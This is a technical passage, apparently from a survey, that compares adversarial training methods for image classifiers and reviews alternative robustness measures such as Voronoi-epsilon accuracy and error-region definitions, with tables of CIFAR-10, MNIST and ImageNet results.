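### Why a large radius can stall training

Ding and colleagues explain the failures through the margin, the distance from an input to the nearest point that the network misclassifies. Suppose a training image has a margin of 4/255 and the training radius is 24/255. The attack finds a point far beyond the boundary, where the network is badly wrong. An update that lowers the loss at this point may leave it misclassified, and the update is not guaranteed to increase the margin and can even shrink it.

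If the radius is smaller than an image's margin, the network classifies every point in the ball correctly, and lowering the worst loss in the ball raises a lower bound on the margin. At the start of training, almost all margins are close to zero, so a large fixed radius exceeds the margin of nearly every image.

To check this, they tracked the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images during standard adversarial training at an l2 radius of 2.5. By the end, 37.8% of the margins were still below 0.05, while some had grown beyond 2.5. Training had enlarged margins that were already large but failed to enlarge those of the difficult images.

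The explanation suggests raising the radius gradually. Ding and colleagues increased it in a straight line from zero to its final value over 50 epochs, and compared the results with training at a fixed radius:

| Training | Clean | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 | Robust at 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| Fixed at 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
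| Raised to 16/255 | 70.68% | 47.00% | 21.72% | 6.54% |
| Fixed at 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.69% |
| Raised to 24/255 | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% | 9.66% |

When the radius was fixed at 24/255, training collapsed and the model gave nearly the same answer for every input. Increasing the radius gradually prevented this, which confirms that the collapse was a failure of optimisation. At 16/255, the gradual increase made little difference.

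The last column shows that robust accuracy at a large radius can be a poor measure of a classifier. The collapsed and rescued networks score practically the same at 24/255, although the collapsed one is useless and the rescued one labels 58% of clean images correctly. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score 10%, more than any network in the comparison.

### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

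Addepalli and colleagues wanted robustness at 16/255 without forcing the original label onto pictures that have changed class. They call a perturbed picture oracle-invariant if people would still give it the original label, and oracle-sensitive if they would not. Ideally, a network's prediction would stay the same on oracle-invariant pictures and match the label people would give on oracle-sensitive ones. People can't label pictures during training, so Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training uses two attacks and assumes that each produces only one kind of picture.

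The radius stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of training and then grows linearly, reaching 8/255 halfway through, 12/255 after three quarters and 16/255 at the end. Until the radius reaches 12/255, the method is close to AWP. The network learns to label the clean picture correctly and to give the perturbed picture the same output.

In the last quarter, the program alternates between two kinds of batch. In one, it assumes that the attack changes the label. PGD moves the picture by up to 24/255, a distance at which attacks on robust networks often produce something resembling another class. The program then cuts every pixel change back to the current radius, say 14/255, and trains the network on this nearer picture with a mixed target:

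target = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x_far)

Here f gives the network's class probabilities, x is the clean picture and x_far is the picture at radius 24/255. The weight α falls from 1 to 0.8 during this phase. Suppose the network gives a clean picture of a frog 90% "frog" and 5% "deer", and gives the far picture 20% "frog" and 70% "deer". With α at 0.8, the target is 76% "frog" and 18% "deer".

This puts less weight on the original label, but the target rarely favors a different one. If the network's probability for "frog" is more than 25 percentage points above its probability for "deer" on the clean picture, "frog" also has the higher probability in the target, whatever the far picture looks like. Training therefore still treats a far picture that people would call a deer mainly as a frog.

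In the other kind of batch, the program assumes that the label stays the same. The attack looks for a perturbation δ that maximises

L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · LPIPS(x, x + δ)

where λ rises from 0 to 1. LPIPS, or Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, passes both pictures through a network and adds up the differences between their activations in its inner layers. Subtracting it steers the attack away from perturbations that alter the content. The usual network for LPIPS, an ordinarily trained AlexNet, failed to tell the two kinds of picture apart. Addepalli and colleagues therefore use the network that they are training, with its weights averaged over time. The target in these batches is the network's output on the clean picture.

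### What the oracle steps contribute

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method reached 80.24% clean accuracy, 51.40% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 22.73% at 16/255. AWP trained at 8/255 has about the same clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is 1.3 points lower at 8/255 and 3.1 points lower at 16/255. Across three repeated runs, the standard deviation of each figure was below 0.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. A larger network showed the same pattern. On SVHN and CIFAR-100, clean accuracy also rose by up to three points. Training up to 16/255 therefore doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy more than training at 8/255 does, though 80% is still about 14 points below what ordinary training achieves with ResNet-18.

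To find out which steps matter, Addepalli and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version | Clean | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius of 16/255, no oracle steps | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% |
| Radius schedule only | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% |
| Schedule and mixed target | 78.47% | 50.60% | 24.05% |
| Schedule and LPIPS | 79.29% | 50.60% | 23.65% |
| Full method | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% |

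The schedule alone, which does not involve the oracle, recovers 5.5 of the 8.6 points of clean accuracy and lowers accuracy at 16/255 by one point. The mixed target and LPIPS together add another three points of clean accuracy and lower accuracy at 16/255 by about two points.

Those two points may not be a real loss, since some of the attacked images may have changed class. Addepalli and colleagues therefore also use Square Attack, which they believe preserves the label because it doesn't follow the network's gradients. Under this attack at 16/255, the schedule alone scored 32.01% and the full method 31.16%. The oracle steps improved clean accuracy and robustness at 8/255, but they did not make this network more robust to the large perturbations that supposedly preserve the label.

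### Can the network stand in for the oracle?

The mixed target relies on the network's own prediction for the far picture, and Addepalli and colleagues collected no human labels to test it. Their evidence is a set of example pictures and a theorem that, for some λ, the LPIPS attack yields a picture that keeps its original label. In the proof, they assume that a change of label always produces a large LPIPS distance in a robust network, which is the point in doubt. The claim is also trivial for a large enough λ, because the attack then barely changes the picture.

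In the study described above, Bartoldson and colleagues showed raters CIFAR-10 pictures on which an attack at 8/255 had fooled a robust network. The majority of raters chose the network's wrong class for only about 11% of these pictures. This rough test suggests that, at 8/255, a robust network's new answer is a poor guide to the answer people would give.

The answer at 24/255 is probably a better guide, since large perturbations often led people to the attacker's target class in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment. But the method applies this answer to an image only 12/255 to 16/255 from the original, which people may still recognise as a frog. The low weight of 0.2 limits the resulting error if they do.

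Adversarial training with PGD does not address invariance adversarial examples, in which the correct label changes but the network's prediction does not. PGD searches only for pictures that the network gets wrong according to the original label, so it does not look for these. If it produced one by chance, training would still use the original label and reinforce the network's mistake.

Addepalli and colleagues also observed that low-contrast images tend to change class under smaller perturbations than high-contrast ones. Their gains over AWP were largest on high-contrast images. If the perturbation needed to change an image's class depends on contrast, a single final radius for all images is a crude choice.

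### A radius for each training image

In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) let the training radius differ between images. They argue that the balls of different classes overlap at commonly used radii, and show a CIFAR-10 bird whose ball of radius 8/255 contains pictures of deer. Those deer pictures are not in the dataset, and the researchers don't measure how often such overlap occurs.

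The training program stores a radius for every training image and updates it once per epoch. It first attacks the image at slightly above the stored radius. If the network still classifies the image correctly, the program increases the radius. Otherwise it attacks at the stored radius, keeps that radius if the network withstands the attack, and reduces it if not. It then averages the result with the old value to avoid sudden jumps. An untrained network fails every attack, which would shrink all the radii, so training begins with about ten epochs at a single fixed radius.

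With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Balaji and colleagues' method raised clean accuracy from 83.20% to 87.26% compared with training at a fixed radius of 8/255, but lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 from 42.36% to 41.16% under PGD with 1,000 steps. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 55.11% to 63.90% and robust accuracy fell from 19.91% to 17.11%. They also trained networks at every fixed radius from 1/255 to 8/255, and on both datasets their method gave a better tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy than those networks did.

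On ImageNet they compared it only with a fixed radius of 16/255, four times the usual test radius. The figures are for ResNet-50:

| Test radius | Fixed at 16/255 | Radius per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 50.99% | 62.71% |
| 4/255 | 50.89% | 61.52% |
| 8/255 | 49.11% | 54.63% |
| 12/255 | 44.71% | 39.90% |
| 16/255 | 35.82% | 22.72% |

The attacks here aim at one randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to withstand than an attack that may end in any wrong class. The adaptive network is better below about 10/255 and worse above that. Some of its advantage may come from a smaller average radius. A network trained at a fixed 4/255 or 8/255 would have been a fairer comparison for the upper rows.

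Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training replaces the stored radius with an estimate of the margin. For each correctly classified image, the program runs PGD and then searches along the direction it found for the point where the network's answer changes. Training lowers the loss at that point, which pushes the boundary away from the image. Once the margin exceeds a chosen cap, the program stops enlarging it. The program trains on misclassified images without perturbing them. Ding and colleagues also mix in the loss on clean images, because without it the loss around each image became so flat that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

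The cap matters much less than the radius in standard training. Raising it from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy only from 88.59% to 84.36%. At a cap of 32/255, robust accuracy was 47.18% at 8/255 and 18.91% at 16/255. Standard training at 8/255 had nearly the same clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy at 16/255 was 6.6 points lower. TRADES did about as well in the same tests, with 84.92% clean accuracy and robust accuracy of 52.92% at 8/255 and 18.23% at 16/255. All of these robust accuracies are upper bounds from PGD attacks.

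Customised adversarial training, by Cheng and colleagues, gives each training example its own radius and softens its label as that radius grows. The radius starts at zero and grows by 0.005, up to a maximum of 8/255, whenever the network withstands an attack at the next larger radius. At 8/255, the label gives the true class a probability of about 72% on average and spreads the rest over the other classes.

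A motivating example has two classes of points, each at least 1.75 from the line that separates them. Adversarial training at a radius of 1 finds a good boundary, but training at a radius of 4 distorts it badly. Points of different classes can be as little as 3.5 apart, so a ball of radius 4 around one point can contain a point of the other class, which the definition then requires the model to misclassify. A radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is far too small to create this conflict.

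For a large network on CIFAR-10, they report 93.48% clean accuracy and 73.38% robust accuracy at 8/255 under a 20-step PGD attack. The robust figure is suspect because it nearly equals the AutoAttack record that Bartoldson and colleagues set four years later with far more training data. When they attacked the same network with a different loss, its robust accuracy fell to 61.88%. A second version, trained partly on that loss, had 71.67% robust accuracy against it but only 89.61% clean accuracy. The paper's summary of its results pairs the clean accuracy of one network with the robust accuracy of the other. In a test on VGG-16, individual radii without softer labels did not significantly improve robust accuracy.

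All three methods set the radius from the network's mistakes. A small radius may mean that an image lies close to another class, or only that the network is weak near that image, in which case reducing the radius can leave that weakness uncorrected. Balaji and colleagues show that many images with small radii look ambiguous, which favours the first explanation, but they did not have people rate the images.

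### Limiting the margin with helper examples

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training also enlarges the margin in some directions by more than robustness requires, and they attribute part of the lost clean accuracy to this. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the excess affects more images as the training radius grows, especially those near the boundary. The perturbed versions of these nearby images then land among clean images of another class.

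The remedy of Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli adds a third kind of picture to the clean and perturbed ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives the formula for this helper example, where x_adv is the picture that PGD found:

x_helper = x + 2 · (x_adv − x)

The helper lies in the same direction as the adversarial example but twice as far away. Training deliberately gives it a wrong label, chosen with the help of a network trained only on clean images. At a training radius of 8/255, the network being trained learns to classify an image 8/255 from a cat as "cat" and one 16/255 away as, for instance, "dog", which keeps the boundary between them. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable gain in clean accuracy without a loss of robustness. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*,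 report a similar benefit from helpers that take less computation. They added these helpers to methods that stop robust accuracy from declining when training goes on too long. Without the helpers, those methods reduce clean accuracy further.

People would probably still see a cat in many of the helper pictures. Robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't count any errors that the wrong labels cause on the helpers, because they lie outside the ball. A test at 16/255 would count those errors, and adversarial training at 16/255 would label such pictures "cat".

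## Can the ball be cut off where another data point is nearer?

While the training methods above mostly adjust the size of the ball, Kim and colleagues change its shape by removing every point that lies closer to another data point than to the centre. They want a measure that still makes sense at large radii, because a model that is robust in a small ball may still be vulnerable to larger perturbations. They cite Ghiasi and colleagues, who attacked models with certified robustness by using perturbations that have a large norm but barely change what the picture shows. The shape comes from *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019), which used it to train networks rather than to evaluate them.

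### How the cut works

Take a finite set X of data points, each with one true label, and a distance d. The Voronoi cell of a data point x is the part of the input space that lies closer to x than to any other data point:

Vor(x) = all points x′ with d(x, x′) < d(z, x′) for every other z in X

The attacker may move x anywhere in the region that the cell and the ball have in common:

R(x) = B(x, ε) ∩ Vor(x)

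Voronoi-epsilon adversarial accuracy, or Voronoi accuracy, is the share of data points x for which the classifier assigns x's label to every point in R(x). A point whose two nearest data points are equally far away belongs to no cell, so the classifier's output there doesn't affect Voronoi accuracy.

Under the l2 norm, each other data point z adds one flat wall, halfway between x and z. Squaring both sides of d(x, x′) < d(z, x′) and cancelling the common term gives a linear condition on x′:

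(z − x) · x′ < (‖z‖² − ‖x‖²) / 2

For the earlier pair, (1,1) in class A and (2,1) in class B, the condition requires the first coordinate of x′ to be below 1.5. The table shows how the region of (1,1) changes as the radius grows, and how the classifier whose boundary is the line at 1.5 scores.

| Radius | Ball around (1,1) extends right to | Region extends right to | Robust accuracy | Voronoi accuracy |
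|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 11 | 1.5 | 0% | 100% |

The regions of two data points x and z cannot overlap, since a shared point would have to be closer to x than to z and also closer to z than to x. No data point therefore lies in another's region, so these regions cannot force a trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy on the given data.

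Deleting only the other data points from each ball would also prevent a forced trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. But the rest of the balls would still overlap, so the best robust accuracy for the pair would still be 50% at any radius of 0.5 or more. Cutting the balls off halfway between the two points makes 100% attainable for both clean and robust accuracy at every radius.

### Small radii

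At small radii the cut removes nothing. Suppose ε is less than half the distance between the two closest data points, and take any x′ in the ball around x. Then d(x, x′) is at most ε. Any other data point z is more than 2ε from x, so by the triangle inequality

d(z, x′) ≥ d(x, z) − d(x, x′) > 2ε − ε = ε

and x′ is closer to x than to z. The whole ball lies inside the cell, and Voronoi accuracy equals robust accuracy.

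If the two closest data points share a class, the two measures can differ at radii well below half the class separation. One could instead cut the ball only where a data point of another class is nearer, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell do in training. Different classes would still have disjoint regions, and the score would equal robust accuracy at every radius below half the class separation (27/255 for the CIFAR-10 training images). The cut would therefore change nothing at the usual radius of 8/255. It cannot explain or recover the ten points of clean accuracy that adversarial training loses at that radius, and it would not exclude pictures like those that Bartoldson and colleagues' raters found invalid.

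The cuts between points of the same class can hide errors. Suppose eleven points of class A lie on a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and one point of class B lies at 10. A classifier answers "B" above 1.2, and the radius is 1.5. The attacker can push every A point past 1.2, so robust accuracy is 1 in 12, or 8%. Under the Voronoi measure, the point at 0.9 can move only between 0.85 and 0.95. Only the point at 1 can still be pushed past 1.2, so the score is 11 in 12, or 92%.

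The classifier is the same for both figures. Adding data of the same class shrinks the cells, and if data filled the space densely, Voronoi accuracy would approach clean accuracy at any radius. If the ball is cut off only where a point of the other class is nearer, the example scores 8% again.

### Large radii and the nearest neighbour

As ε grows without limit, the ball eventually covers the entire cell. Kim and colleagues call the limit of Voronoi accuracy "global Voronoi-epsilon robustness". They prove that the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest data point, maximises this robustness, and that any other classifier that does so differs from it only on the boundaries between cells.

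The first half holds because x is the closest data point to every point in R(x), so the classifier correctly assigns each of them the label of x. Its Voronoi accuracy is therefore 100% at every radius.

For the second half, suppose some classifier f also reaches 100% in the limit. Voronoi accuracy never rises as ε grows, so f has 100% accuracy at every radius. Since the data set is finite, f is right throughout the region R(x) of every data point x. Any x′ that is not on a boundary lies in the cell of some x, and also in R(x) once ε is at least d(x, x′). So f gives x′ the label of x, as the nearest-neighbour classifier does.

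Under the l2 norm, the exception for boundaries is harmless because they have no volume. Under the l-infinity norm, they can fill whole areas. The point (1.2, 3) is to the left of the line midway between (1,1) and (2,1), yet its l-infinity distance to both is 2, because the larger difference is in the second coordinate. A large wedge above the pair and another below it belong to neither cell, and the measure doesn't count what a classifier does there. Kim and colleagues say that data points will almost never lie on a boundary in practice, but only for lp norms with p strictly between 1 and infinity, which excludes the l-infinity norm used in most benchmark results.

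A score of 100% also doesn't mean the nearest-neighbour classifier is hard to attack in the ordinary sense. In *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2021) search outwards from an input for the smallest perturbation that makes such a classifier err. When the classifier uses a single neighbour, this search ends at a boundary between cells of different classes. In the two-point example, the boundary is 0.5 away from either point, and under the Voronoi measure the attacker can't cross it.

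### An earlier version of the measure

The same theorem appears in Kim and Malde (2020), in *Proper Measure for Adversarial Robustness*, for a measure they called genuine adversarial accuracy. Their motivating example is a line on which the inputs of class −1 fill the interval from −2 to −1 and those of class +1 fill the interval from 1 to 2. Three classifiers label all of these inputs correctly:

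- f1 switches to "+1" at 1, right at the edge of the positive inputs.
- f2 switches at 0, but also answers "+1" everywhere below −4.
- f3 switches at 0 and nowhere else.

The sensible choice is f3, but f2 and f3 have the same robust accuracy at every radius. An attacker needs to move an input by more than 2 to get below −4, and at a radius of 2 every input can already cross 0. Adding up robust accuracy over all radii doesn't distinguish them either, since the area under the curve is 1.5 for all three classifiers. If the attacker has to move each input by exactly ε, f2 scores 50% and f3 scores 0% from a radius of 6 onwards, because every positive input that moves left lands below −4, where f2 predicts "+1".

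Genuine adversarial accuracy also moves inputs by exactly ε, but it counts a point x′ only if no other data point is closer to it, and it leaves out data points that have no such x′. Under this measure, f3 has 100% at every radius and f2 drops to 50% beyond a radius of 2, as one would want. However, very few inputs affect the score. At a radius of 0.5, only the four ends of the two intervals qualify, so the score is an average over four points and does not reflect how common they are. For f1, it is 75% at radii below 1 and returns to 100% above that, although f1 has not improved.

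In another example from the same work, the two classes are a circle and the straight line it is standing on, so there is no gap between them. However small the balls are, some ball around a point on the line contains points of the circle. The points equally far from the line and the circle form a parabola between them (y = x²/4 for a circle of radius 1). Cutting the balls off at this parabola removes the conflict, and a classifier with the parabola as its boundary is right everywhere except where the classes touch.

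Points at exactly one distance can form disconnected pieces, which are awkward to search with PGD. Kim and Malde therefore described a variant that allows all distances up to ε within the cell, and the later paper uses this variant as its measure.

### Computing the region

By the triangle inequality above, a data point more than 2ε from x cannot cut the ball around x. Even in a large data set, it's therefore enough to find the neighbours within 2ε and use only their walls.

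At large radii that may still be most of the data. In an appendix to a preprint of their paper, Kim and colleagues give bounds that use only the m nearest neighbours:

- The outer region is the full ball, cut by m walls. It leaves out some cuts, so it is too large, and accuracy on it is a lower bound on Voronoi accuracy.
- The inner region is a smaller ball, cut by the same m walls. Its radius is just under half the distance to the next neighbour, so no further walls can reach it. Accuracy on it is an upper bound.

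For example, a set might contain the point (1,−1), with a radius of 1.5, along with (2,−1), (0,0), (2,−2), (1,1), (−1,−1), (2,1) and (−2,1). The three nearest neighbours of (1,−1) are at l2 distances of 1, 1.41 and 1.41, and the next is 2 away, so three walls give the exact region for any radius below 1. At 1.5 they give only bounds, because the outer region still contains points such as (1.4, 0.2), which is closer to (1,1).

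Searching the region for errors requires a small change to PGD. Kim and Malde say to project each new point onto the ball and then onto the cell. Under the l2 norm, the second projection cannot push the point back out of the ball, because the cell is convex and projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside it, here x. As with robust accuracy, the search may miss errors, and then even the score on the outer region is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

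### Training on the cells

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had the opposite complaint, that the ball covers too little. They model each class as a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space and want a classifier to be right within ε of every point on the surface, including points between training images.

Suppose the surfaces of different classes are at least 2r apart, ε is less than r, and every point on a surface has a training image of its own class within δ. An input within ε of a surface is then at most ε + δ from a training image of its own class and at least 2r − ε from any other class, so the nearest-neighbour classifier is right if δ is below 2(r − ε). If a classifier is guaranteed to be right only within r of each training image, covering the same inputs requires ε + δ ≤ r. This limits δ to r − ε, half the nearest-neighbour bound.

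This factor has a large effect in many dimensions. For two parallel flat surfaces 2 apart, with ε at 0.5, the exact limits on δ are 1.41 for the nearest-neighbour classifier and 0.87 for the balls. The number of images needed to cover a k-dimensional surface grows like (1/δ)^k. Salvatore and colleagues estimate roughly 20 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 class, and at 20 dimensions the balls need about 18,000 times as many images as the nearest-neighbour classifier.

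But this compares guarantees, and a real network does not behave arbitrarily as soon as an input leaves a ball. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested networks on two parallel planes in spaces with 10 and 500 extra dimensions, and averaged accuracy under attack over all radii up to the largest one they tried. With 10 extra dimensions, standard adversarial training averaged 0.94 and training on the cells averaged 0.99. With 500, the averages were 0.87 and 0.92. Training on the cells improved accuracy, but standard training still did much better than its guarantee ensures.

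Their training method replaces the ball in Mądry and colleagues' objective with the Voronoi cell, so there is no radius to choose. For each training image, the program finds the ten nearest images in every other class, or 90 images in a dataset with ten classes. It then takes gradient steps away from the training image and stops when the next step would land closer to one of those 90 than to the training image. The program does not project steps back into the cell, because l-infinity cells need not be convex.

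On MNIST, the network trained on cells was about as robust as the published network of Mądry and colleagues up to a radius of 0.3, the radius the published network was trained for. At 0.4, the network trained on cells kept 76.3% accuracy, while the published one kept 2.6%. A fairer comparison is with a network that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained at 0.4 with standard adversarial training. Its accuracy averaged 0.76 over all radii, compared with 0.81 for the network trained on cells and 0.67 for the published one. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on cells and the published network both averaged 0.29, but the one trained on cells had lower clean accuracy.

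The attacks were the one-step method behind the panda and its iterated version, both weak by later standards, so the true figures may be lower. The comparison at 0.4 has a second problem, because people often see a different digit after a change that large. Such a digit would lie outside its original cell only if another data point were within 0.4 of it, and the closest MNIST digits of different classes are 0.737 apart. Most of these digits therefore almost certainly stay in their original cells and keep the old label. Some of the 76.3% may reflect the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues warned about.

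The distances may also explain why clean accuracy fell on CIFAR-10. When cells are cut only where a point of another class is nearer, every cell contains a ball with a radius of about 27/255, and most cells are larger. Training on these cells is therefore like training at a very large radius, which lowers clean accuracy for the reasons given in the previous section.

### What agreement with the nearest neighbour is worth

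Kim and colleagues conclude that Voronoi accuracy measures how closely a classifier agrees with the nearest-neighbour classifier. Its usefulness at large radii therefore depends on how good the nearest-neighbour classifier is. The theorem doesn't show how well the nearest-neighbour classifier generalises, because it covers only the data points used to draw the cells.

Kim and Malde calculated how well the classifier generalises by removing each training image in turn and labelling it by its closest remaining neighbour. The table lists their results beside the test accuracy they quote for neural networks trained by Tsipras and colleagues.

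| Dataset and norm | Nearest neighbour | Network, ordinary training | Network, adversarial training (radius) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l2 | 97.29% | 99.31% | 99.41% (0.5), 99.24% (1.5) |
| MNIST, l-infinity | 73.67% | 99.31% | 99.36% (0.1), 98.99% (0.2), 97.79% (0.3) |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 35.08% | 92.20% | 91.77% (20/255), 88.38% (80/255), 75.75% (320/255) |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 16.79% | 92.20% | 89.64% (2/255), 86.54% (4/255), 79.57% (8/255) |

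Under the l-infinity norm, the classifier with a perfect Voronoi score on the CIFAR-10 training images correctly labels about one in six new images, compared with one in ten for guessing. A network that moved closer to this classifier at large radii would have to give up most of its ability to recognise new images.

Kim and Malde use the same figures to explain the trade-off in trained networks. At small radii, robust accuracy equals their measure, so adversarial training pushes a network towards the nearest-neighbour classifier. Clean accuracy falls if that classifier generalises badly, but not if it generalises well, as it does on MNIST with the l2 norm.

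The pattern fits only loosely. On MNIST the l-infinity norm gives a much worse nearest-neighbour classifier than l2, but adversarial training at a radius of 0.1 still raised clean accuracy slightly. The differences at the smallest MNIST radii are 5 or 10 digits out of 10,000, too few to support either reading. A bigger problem is that agreeing with the nearest-neighbour classifier in a small ball means very little, because any classifier that labels the ball around a training image correctly does so, including a perfect one. At 8/255 the adversarially trained network still labels 79.57% of new images correctly, nearly five times the nearest-neighbour figure, so it cannot be copying that classifier far from the training data.

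The published paper by Kim and colleagues contains no benchmark experiments and reports no Voronoi accuracy for any trained network on real images. It therefore leaves open whether Voronoi accuracy would rank networks differently from robust accuracy at radii where the cuts begin to matter.

The assumption that every input has one true label is also doubtful for real data. Kim and Malde show pairs of MNIST digits that have different labels but look confusingly alike, the closest of them only 2.4 apart in the l2 norm. A boundary halfway between two such digits separates the labels that the dataset happens to give them. As a speculative proposal for noisy inputs, they suggest averaging many nearest-neighbour classifiers, each built after randomly shifting the data points. Averaging smooths the boundary but may mislabel some of the original points, so perfect accuracy on the data is no longer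 guaranteed.

### When the true classifier loses points

The true label need not change halfway between two data points, even when labels are unambiguous. Suppose inputs lie on a line, with everything below 0 in class A and everything above 0 in class B. The data set contains one point from class A at −1 and one from class B at 3.

The boundary between the two cells is at 1. At a radius of 1.5, the region around the point at −1 runs from −2.5 to 0.5. The true classifier correctly labels inputs between 0 and 0.5 as "B", but the measure counts this as an error because it uses the label "A" for the whole region. The region around the point at 3 runs from 1.5 to 4.5, and the true classifier makes no errors there. The true classifier therefore scores 50%, while a classifier that switches at 1, and is wrong about every input between 0 and 1, scores 100%.

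The points are 4 apart and the radius is below 2, so ordinary robust accuracy makes the same mistake. A larger radius doesn't fix it, because from 2 upwards the region around −1 extends to 1 and the true classifier stays at 50%. The cut prevents one data point from being an adversarial example for another, but it leaves the invariance adversarial examples that lie between them.

More data would help in this example. If the points were 0.1 apart along the whole line, the cutoff halfway between neighboring points of different classes would be at most 0.05 from the true boundary. But images have thousands of pixel values, so covering their space this densely would take an unattainable number of points, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images evidently fall far short. Kim and Malde also describe softer training labels, which give each class a probability inversely proportional to its distance from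 the input. At 0.5, these labels give class A a probability of 62.5% and class B 37.5%, so the wrong class is still the more likely one, but with less certainty.

Kim and colleagues answer that d need not be a pixel norm and may be a learned distance. This works in the example, where dividing all positive numbers by 3 before measuring distances moves the point at 3 to 1 and puts the wall exactly at 0. But choosing the factor of 3 required knowing where the true boundary was. Kim and colleagues count it as an advantage that their measure needs no reference classifier. Using a learned distance loses much of that advantage, because Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance fully aligned with human judgement is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

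## Can an error be judged by the true label of the perturbed input?

In the example with data points at −1 and 3, the true classifier would get a perfect score if its answer at each perturbed point were compared with the true label there.

### Three definitions of an error

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare the perturbed prediction with. Take a classifier f, an oracle O and a point x′ in the ball around x. The attack succeeds under the definition of

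- prediction change if f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- corrupted instance if f(x′) ≠ O(x)
- error region if f(x′) ≠ O(x′)

Robust accuracy, as used so far, follows the corrupted-instance definition, in which x′ is a damaged copy of x and the classifier must recover x's label. Under the third definition, the attacker must reach the error region, which is the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

In the example, every input below 0 belongs to class A and every input above 0 to class B. The table gives the share of the two data points that withstand every attack at a radius of 1.5.

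| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True classifier, switches at 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Switches at 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Always answers "A" | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The classifier that switches at 1 scores better under the corrupted-instance definition, and the true classifier scores better under the error-region definition. The prediction-change definition does not use true labels, so a classifier that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score. Zhang and Sun set aside that definition of robustness for this reason.

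If the true label stays the same throughout every ball, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree. If the classifier also labels every clean input correctly, all three definitions agree. Diochnos and colleagues accept both assumptions for images that look alike to people, but show how far the definitions can differ in other cases.

The paper studies inputs made of random bits, where a rule answers "yes" only if every bit on its list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 10 bits, and a classifier has learned a list of 100 that includes those 10. Both answer "no" to almost every random input. To change the classifier's answer, an attacker has to turn about 50 zeros on its list into ones. But turning the 5 or so zeros on the true rule's list into ones changes the true answer to "yes" while the classifier still answers "no". The classifier therefore looks about ten times as robust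 under the first two definitions as it does under the third, which uses the true label of the perturbed input.

### Why the true classifier has no errors

Suppose every point has exactly one true label, and let f = O. An error under the third definition requires a point x′ with f(x′) ≠ O(x′). No such point exists, so the true classifier has 100% error-region accuracy at every radius, and 100% clean accuracy too. More generally, any classifier with 100% error-region accuracy has 100% clean accuracy, because each input lies in its own ball.

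If errors are judged by the true label of the perturbed input, one classifier can maximize both clean and error-region accuracy, but the two measures can still rank imperfect classifiers differently. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the radius is 0.05. A classifier that is wrong only between 0.45 and 0.55 has 90% clean accuracy and 80% error-region accuracy. Another is wrong on 50 evenly spaced intervals of length 0.001. Its clean accuracy is 95%, but its error-region accuracy is zero because every input lies within 0.05 of an error.

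In high dimensions, even a small error region can be close to almost every input. For uniformly random strings of n bits, Diochnos and colleagues show that an attacker who may flip about 1.17 · √n bits can raise any classifier's error from 1% to 50%. With 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips.

The number of ones in such a string averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The 1% of strings with the fewest ones have at most about 4,884, so flipping up to about 117 bits per string is enough to bring half of all strings into that set. An isoperimetric theorem shows that no other set of the same size is harder to reach. Diochnos and colleagues concede that such results don't cover the distributions that produce real images.

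### How hard it is to learn under each definition

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) studies the same two definitions, but calls the corrupted-instance error "constant in the ball" and the error-region error "exact in the ball". Its inputs are also strings of n bits, and it examines how many random labelled examples a learner needs to withstand an attacker who can flip a few bits of an input.

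Parity rules show the weakness of the constant-in-the-ball definition. A parity rule labels a string by whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so once an attacker can flip a single bit, the true rule itself has a constant-in-the-ball error of 100%, even though its exact-in-the-ball error is zero.

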